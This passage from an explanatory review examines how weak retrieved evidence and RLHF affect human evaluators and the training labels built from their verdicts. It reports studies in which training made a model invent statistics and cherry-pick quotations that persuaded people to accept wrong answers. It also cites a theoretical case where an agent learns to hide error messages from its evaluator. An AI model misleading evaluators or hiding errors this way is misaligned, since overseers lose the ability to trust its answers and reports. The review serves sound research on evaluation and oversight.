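| General | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |

The model's accuracy barely changed, but people approved of its answers more often, by 6.0 points with the task-specific reward and 9.4 with the general one. About half of the model's answers were correct. Assuming exactly half were, discernment is 100 minus twice the evaluators' error rate. On that assumption, discernment fell from about 14 points to −17 with the task-specific reward, which is worse than chance, and from 18 to 4 with the general one.

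An evaluator who chose "not sure" counted as rejecting the answer, so some of the errors on correct answers expressed doubt, but this can't explain the rise in false acceptance. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with one reward and 76% with the other, so a few gullible people can't explain it either. The evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after training.

Wen and colleagues then trained the model with the true answers as the reward and tested it on 160 of the 250 questions. The model's accuracy improved, and false acceptance rose much less than with the other rewards. This supports the explanation that flaws in the reward, rather than training itself, made wrong answers more convincing.

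In a parallel experiment, ten students had ten minutes to judge computer programs and gathered their own evidence by writing tests. Their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The training had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. One faulty program passed all four tests that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. Evidence that people gather themselves can therefore also mislead them if training has favoured answers that pass the checks people usually make.

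### Invented and cherry-picked support

The model invented evidence even before training, but people often noticed that it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, they found the invented evidence more convincing. One question was about the effects of redirecting money towards open-access journals, which are free to read. The trained model chose the wrong answer, that publishers would receive more money, and supported it with invented passages full of statistics. An evaluator agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

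The invented figures were mainly about how much the British and Australian economies would gain from open access. Even if they had been real, they wouldn't have shown that publishers would gain, so an evaluator could have rejected the passage as off-topic without checking the numbers.

The model also selected genuine sentences that seemed to favour a wrong answer. In one science-fiction story, robots called the Belphins govern Earth, but the model argued that they are an alien race. Before training, it quoted a character who insists that everyone is happy, and the evaluator saw that this didn't rule out robots. After training, it quoted passages about the Belphins' origin beyond the stars, and the evaluator concluded that the argument provided the necessary evidence. Searching the story for those quotations would only have confirmed that they were real, so the evaluator needed to find a passage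 that the argument had left out.

The model's arguments were also more consistent after training. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. Wen and colleagues chose these examples from the evaluators' comments and don't report how often each type of argument occurred, so it is unclear how much of the rise in false acceptance came from misleading evidence and how much from better writing.

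One possible defence is to show the case against an answer as well as the case for it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation, with 25 people for each. Explanations that gave both the merits and the flaws of an answer produced the least false trust, which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The ranking is tentative because the groups were small. Si and colleagues also found a drawback, which is that arguments for both sides made people less accurate when the single explanation would have been right.

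### Was the training realistic?

The most serious criticism of the experiment is that the reward models used to train the model were not given the story. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found this by examining the code, and reported it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right, but could not check it against the text.

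The model had a similar problem during training, because the code cut each story to a short extract from its opening. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the extracts lacked the information needed to answer the question. In most cases, the model therefore couldn't learn to be right, but it could still learn to be persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

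They then repaired the set-up for the general reward by giving both models the full story, replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and having the model reason before it answered. Accuracy now rose along with the reward, from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

The change of model or instructions may have mattered as well as the missing text. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but removed the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not have enough computing time to separate the possible causes, and did not retrain with the task-specific reward.

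Wen's team replied that the limits were deliberate because real evaluators often can't check a long text in the time they have. This is true of many evaluators, but it doesn't justify hiding the text from the model that is supposed to answer the question. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward models' inputs, which don't include the story, but the main text presents the training as standard practice and doesn't discuss the omission. The critics accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. They doubt that this experiment shows how often ordinary training does so, or how large the effect is.

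The criticism does not undermine the human results, because the evaluators had the full text. Experienced readers given three minutes accepted far more wrong answers after training had made the arguments more persuasive. It is uncertain how often training produces such models. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the wrong answers that remained after their repairs, still more than a quarter of the total, were easier or harder for people to catch.

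The flawed set-up also resembles a retrieval failure. A chatbot whose retriever misses the necessary passage can't work out the answer from its evidence, just as Wen's model couldn't from its extracts. It might say that the evidence is insufficient if its training rewarded that, but if the training rewarded only approval from people or reward models that couldn't detect what was missing, it could learn to fill the gap with something convincing.

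## What weak evidence does to labels used to train and grade AI

When developers use people's verdicts as labels, the damage from weak evidence depends first on how often it occurs. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, measured this in November 2026 with 293 claims from FEVER, AVeriTeC's collection of real-world claims, and FEVER 2.0, a follow-up to FEVER with claims written to defeat fact-checking software.

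The researchers checked every claim twice. The first time, the software searched a small store that contained only evidence chosen by annotators. The second time, it searched either 5.4 million Wikipedia pages or, for each AVeriTeC claim, a large archive of web documents. After each search, a judge read at most eight passages and gave a verdict. For claims that had annotators' evidence, the table shows how often those passages included all of it.

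| Source of claims | Small store | Full collection |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 65 of 66 | 54 of 66 |
| FEVER 2.0 | 62 of 62 | 55 of 62 |
| AVeriTeC | 99 of 100 | 6 of 99 |

The last figure probably exaggerates the problem. For the full archives, the researchers counted evidence as complete only if the judge received a passage from every web page the annotators had cited, even though another page might have settled the claim. For 60 of the 99 claims, the archive lacked at least one cited page. But even when the archive had every cited page, the judge received passages from all of them for only 6 of 39 claims, and those weren't necessarily the right passages.

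The judge was a language model with 9 billion parameters, so its verdicts don't show how people would have done. But the counts in the table would be the same for a human reader, because they describe the passages.

On 65 claims from FEVER and FEVER 2.0 labelled "not enough information", the judge made more mistakes when it had related evidence. It would be worth testing whether people do too. With the small stores, the judge labelled 38 of 39 claims correctly when the store had nothing on the claim's subject, but only 11 of 26 when the store held evidence for a related claim. With the full Wikipedia collection, which has pages on all these subjects, it labelled 14 of 65 correctly, and nearly all its errors were definite verdicts. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether some of those verdicts rested on evidence that the annotators had missed.

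### From recall to accuracy

If recall is the share of claims for which the verifier gets sufficient evidence, then

accuracy = recall × accuracy with sufficient evidence + (1 − recall) × accuracy without it

In the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, people who saw a mixture of passages were 78% accurate with useful ones and 65% accurate with unhelpful ones, which were on topic but did not help answer the question. At 80% recall, roughly what the software achieved on FEVER, the formula gives 0.8 × 78 + 0.2 × 65, or about 75%. At 50% recall, it gives about 72%. Raising recall by ten points adds only 1.3 points of accuracy, mainly because these people made so many mistakes with useful passages. If recall were below about 38%, they would score less than the 70% that someone would get by accepting every answer.

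The formula is exact if both accuracy figures come from the same claims and readers as the recall. With figures from another experiment, it gives an estimate, which assumes that claims with missing evidence are no harder than the rest and that all insufficient passages do as much harm as Goyal's unhelpful ones. The second assumption is doubtful because the model judge's accuracy on claims it couldn't decide fell from 97% to 42% when the store contained related evidence. A single figure for "accuracy without sufficient evidence" can therefore hide large differences.

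### What an approval is worth

A developer who trains a model on approved answers needs to know how many of them are wrong. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct and people approve them at the rates Goyal and colleagues found. With useful passages, people approve 93% of the correct answers and 53% of the wrong ones, or about 65 correct answers and 16 wrong ones. With unhelpful passages, they approve 74% of the correct answers and 60% of the wrong ones, or about 52 correct answers and 18 wrong ones.

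| Share of labels that are mistaken | Useful passages | Unhelpful passages |
|---|---|---|
| Approved answers that are wrong | 20% | 26% |
| Rejected answers that are correct | 26% | 60% |

An approval based on an unhelpful passage is only weak evidence that the answer is correct. Its likelihood ratio is 0.74/0.60, or about 1.23. Since 30% of the answers were wrong to begin with, an approval raises the probability that an answer is correct from 70% to about 74%.

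The rejection labels are worse. With unhelpful passages, people reject about 18 correct answers and 12 wrong ones, so a developer who used the rejected answers as examples of mistakes would be using mostly correct answers. This problem grows as models improve. If only 10% of answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, 85% of the rejected answers would be correct.

The difference between accepting 53% and 60% of wrong answers could easily be due to chance. If the true rate were 57% with both kinds of passage, about 21% of approved answers would be wrong with useful passages and 25% with unhelpful ones. Most of the gap in the share of approved answers that are wrong therefore comes from people rejecting more correct answers when the passages were unhelpful.

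### Why more raters may not help

Developers often collect several verdicts on each answer and take the majority. This works if each rater is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose instead that each rater accepts a particular wrong answer with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The probability that at least three of five accept it is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

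The majority accepts the wrong answer 68% of the time, more often than a single rater does. With 25 raters, it does so about 85% of the time.

Majority voting still helps with correct answers. If each rater accepts a correct answer 74% of the time, a majority of five accepts it 89% of the time. The developer rejects fewer correct answers, but the share of approved answers that are wrong falls only from 26% to 25%.

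The calculation assumes that every wrong answer is equally convincing. Suppose instead that raters accept half of the wrong answers with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. A single rater still accepts 60% of wrong answers on average, but a majority of five now accepts 58%. The majority rejects most of the unconvincing answers but almost none of the convincing ones, so convincing answers make up 86% of the wrong answers it approves. Adding raters can therefore reduce the number of mistakes while making a larger share of the remaining ones answers with the most persuasive evidence.

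### Random mistakes and mistakes that follow the passage

The pattern of mistakes in a set of labels can affect a model trained on them more than the number of mistakes does. Suppose two sets of labels are each 80% accurate. In the first, the mistakes are random. In the second, 20% of the answers are wrong but repeat the words of a retrieved passage. Raters approve all of these and label every other answer correctly.

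Given enough data, a model can learn the most common label for each kind of answer. A model trained on the first set learns to judge every answer correctly, because the correct label is the most common one for every kind of answer. A model trained on the second set learns to approve wrong answers that match a passage, and its accuracy stays at 80%. If the developer then grades both models with new labels from the second set's raters, the better model agrees with only 80% of the labels and the worse one agrees with all of them.

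Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, draw the same distinction for errors caused by stress among the people who compare AI answers. Independent errors centred on the right judgment tend to average out as labels accumulate, but a persistent shift in one direction can remain even if the raters work independently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose ways to look for such a shift but have not yet run an experiment.

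Agreement between raters doesn't reveal a mistake that they all make. Li and Cai (2026) prove a version of this in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for a student model that learns from several imperfect supervisors. The supervisors' disagreements show how their errors differ but not the error they share. The proof covers only students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, which excludes most training of large language models.

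Their theory also shows why label accuracy can be a poor guide to the student's accuracy. The student learns the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one of their examples, the supervisors have the same average squared error in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. By the same reasoning, a model that sees the retrieved passages could learn when those passages mislead raters. If it sees only the answers, it might treat some of the raters' mistakes as noise, unless it finds another clue, such as confident wording.

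Standard methods for correcting labels may not solve this problem. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that most assume a uniform error rate within each class of label, whereas errors in preference data depend on the item. For example, if raters approve of 60% of wrong answers on average, a uniform correction applies that rate to every wrong answer, whether or not it comes with a persuasive passage.

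Training can also make such mistakes more common, as it did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where the model became more convincing but not more accurate. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyzes a simple theoretical case in which the evaluator sees only a log of an AI agent's commands. Under some conditions, an agent trained on that evaluator's approval learns to hide error messages from the log.

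### A third verdict

Letting raters decline to answer has the best experimental support of the proposed changes, though none of that support comes from fact-checking. *Double or Nothing* (2014) tested an "I'm not sure" option on Amazon's crowdsourcing site, in nine tasks that included labelling images and transcribing speech. Each task included a few check questions with known answers, and workers weren't told which ones they were. In one version of the payment rule, the reward started at 10 cents, doubled for each check question answered correctly, and dropped to zero if any was answered wrong. Skipping a check question left the reward unchanged.

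Under that rule, a worker who is right with probability p multiplies the reward by 2p on average, so answering is better than skipping only if p is above 0.5. A rater choosing between "true" and "false" can reach 0.5 by guessing, so verdicts would need a stricter rule. If a correct answer multiplied the reward by 4/3 instead, a rater who was less than 75% sure would earn more on average by skipping.

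Workers who could skip questions made far fewer errors on the ones they attempted than workers who had to answer everything, with 35 workers per task for each method. Their majority votes in the five multiple-choice tasks also contained fewer errors in most cases, often half as many or less. The experiment changed the skip option and the payment rule together, so it can't show which of them helped. None of the fact-checking experiments described earlier randomly assigned whether people had a third verdict available.

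*Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (2016) notes that developers also have to pay for "unsure" responses to keep workers honest, so the same budget buys fewer labels. If raters found the evidence inconclusive for 42% of claims, as Song and colleagues' annotators did, 1,000 paid judgments would yield 580 definite verdicts. The paper works out mathematically when offering the option still saves money.

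Developers also need a rule for when one annotator gives a definite verdict and another chooses "not enough information". In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators recorded the web address and passage behind each judgment, and a "supported" or "refuted" label overrode "not enough information" because it came with evidence. This rule is sensible if the main problem is that annotators miss evidence. If each of three people independently has a 60% chance of finding the decisive passage, at least one finds it 94% of the time, while a majority finds it only 65% of the time.

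The same rule works badly if the main problem is people seeing support where there is none. If each of three people has a 20% chance of reading support into an insufficient passage, at least one does so 49% of the time, while a majority does so 10% of the time. Two more annotators relabelled 50 claims using the recorded passages, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94%. This check gives some protection against over-reading, but people who see only the recorded passage can't notice contrary evidence elsewhere.

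### Asking first whether the evidence is enough

Another proposal is to ask raters whether the evidence is sufficient before asking whether the answer is correct. *SAFE-MR* (2026), which deals with rumours in posts that combine text and images, treats sufficiency as a separate label. A language model proposed the labels and people reviewed them. A second reviewer checked 600 sets of evidence without seeing the first reviewer's answers, and the two agreed on 82%. This shows that people can apply the label fairly consistently, but it doesn't show whether asking about sufficiency makes their verdicts more accurate.

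A general question about sufficiency may not be enough. In *The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024), 1,261 Americans read about a school that was running out of water and might merge with another. A control group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral fact. The others read the neutral fact and the arguments for only one side.

About 55% of the control group recommended merging, compared with roughly 88% of those who read only the arguments for it and 23% of those who read only the arguments against. People with half the information still rated what they had as adequate as the control group rated theirs, and they were more confident in their recommendation (71 versus 65 out of 100).

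The participants rated the information after making their recommendation, so they may have been defending that choice. Asking for the ratings first could work better. The ratings also combined sufficiency with relevance and trustworthiness, and a half-length article can still be relevant and trustworthy.

A more specific prompt might help raters notice a gap in the evidence. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* cites earlier findings that alerting people to missing information reduces this kind of error, but notes that someone has to provide the alert. For the claim about "Alicia Vikander", an interface could ask the rater to mark the sentence that gives her nationality. A person or a model would first have to work out what the evidence must show, and no experiment described here has tested this approach on verifiers.

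### Planting items with known answers

Hidden test items can measure the mistakes that raters share. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on subjects the specialists had chosen. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests, mostly sentences in which the researchers had planted an error, such as a misattributed citation or a conclusion that went beyond the evidence. The specialists knew about the tests and knew that their full pay depended on passing them, but they judged only 60.8% of them correctly.

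Four out of five hidden claims were unsupported, so someone who rejected everything would have scored about 80%. The experts must therefore have accepted many of the planted errors. Their score doesn't show how accurate they were on the other claims, most of which were supported.

These tests planted false claims rather than insufficient passages. A proposed version for retrieved evidence would pair some answers with passages that careful annotators had already agreed were insufficient, then count how often raters still gave a definite verdict.

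A developer could use the results to adjust totals. If raters accept 74% of correct test answers and 60% of wrong ones, and they approve 70% of the remaining answers, the estimated share of correct answers among those is (70 − 60)/(74 − 60), or about 71%. An error of one point in the 70% approval rate would change this estimate by seven points, compared with 2.5 points using the rates for useful passages. The adjustment also doesn't identify which approved answers are wrong.

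Measuring an individual rater's accuracy takes many test items. For a rater who gets 60% right, the score has a standard error of about 11 percentage points with 20 items and 5 with 100. Pooling results across raters to measure the labelling procedure as a whole may be more practical.

### Recording recall and searching again

Pavlíček and colleagues advise researchers to report both accuracy and how much of the needed evidence reached the judge. They also recommend recording evidence by passage instead of by page, and repeating the measurements on a fixed set of claims whenever the collection changes. They demonstrated the first practice on software and did not test the other two. Nobody knows in advance what the complete evidence for a new AI answer is, so a developer would have to search exhaustively for the evidence on a sample of answers.

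Recording recall would show which labels need another look, but it wouldn't correct them. Some projects already review labels for this reason. *VeriTrail* used the annotators' majority verdict for 81% of claims and a label from one of the paper's authors for the rest. Some claims got an author's label because they needed evidence from outside the supplied articles or because the annotators had missed something relevant. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) has annotators look for outside evidence when the supplied reference can't settle a claim, so they don't mark a true detail as an error just because the reference leaves it out.

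A second search helps most if it fails on different claims from the first. If two independent searches each find sufficient evidence for 80% of claims, together they would find it for 96%. But a second search with the same tools may fail on the same claims. In the full Wikipedia collection, the first search by Pavlíček and colleagues failed to deliver complete evidence for 19 of 128 claims. An independent search of the same quality would have found it for about 16 of those. When the model instead wrote its own questions and follow-up searches, it found complete evidence for only five of the 19, and lost it for two claims where the first search had found it.

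*TSVer* (2025), a dataset of claims about statistics, used second readers who had not seen the fact-checker's article, as AVeriTeC did. These readers may notice that something is missing from the record, but they start from the same selection of evidence, so their review does not replace a second search.

Huang and colleagues came closest to testing a second search on people. After the experts gave their own verdicts, AI agents searched for evidence and challenged the verdicts they disagreed with, and the experts decided each dispute. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9% over three rounds with increasingly capable agents. No comparison group rechecked the claims without an agent, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time.

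The researchers' breakdown of these decisions suggests that the experts did more than defer to the agents. In 22.4% of cases, they replaced a wrong verdict with the agent's correct one. In 13.3%, they kept a correct verdict although the agent was wrong, and the agent misled them in only 2.8%. In the 11.2% of cases where both the expert and the agent started with the wrong verdict, the expert never corrected it.
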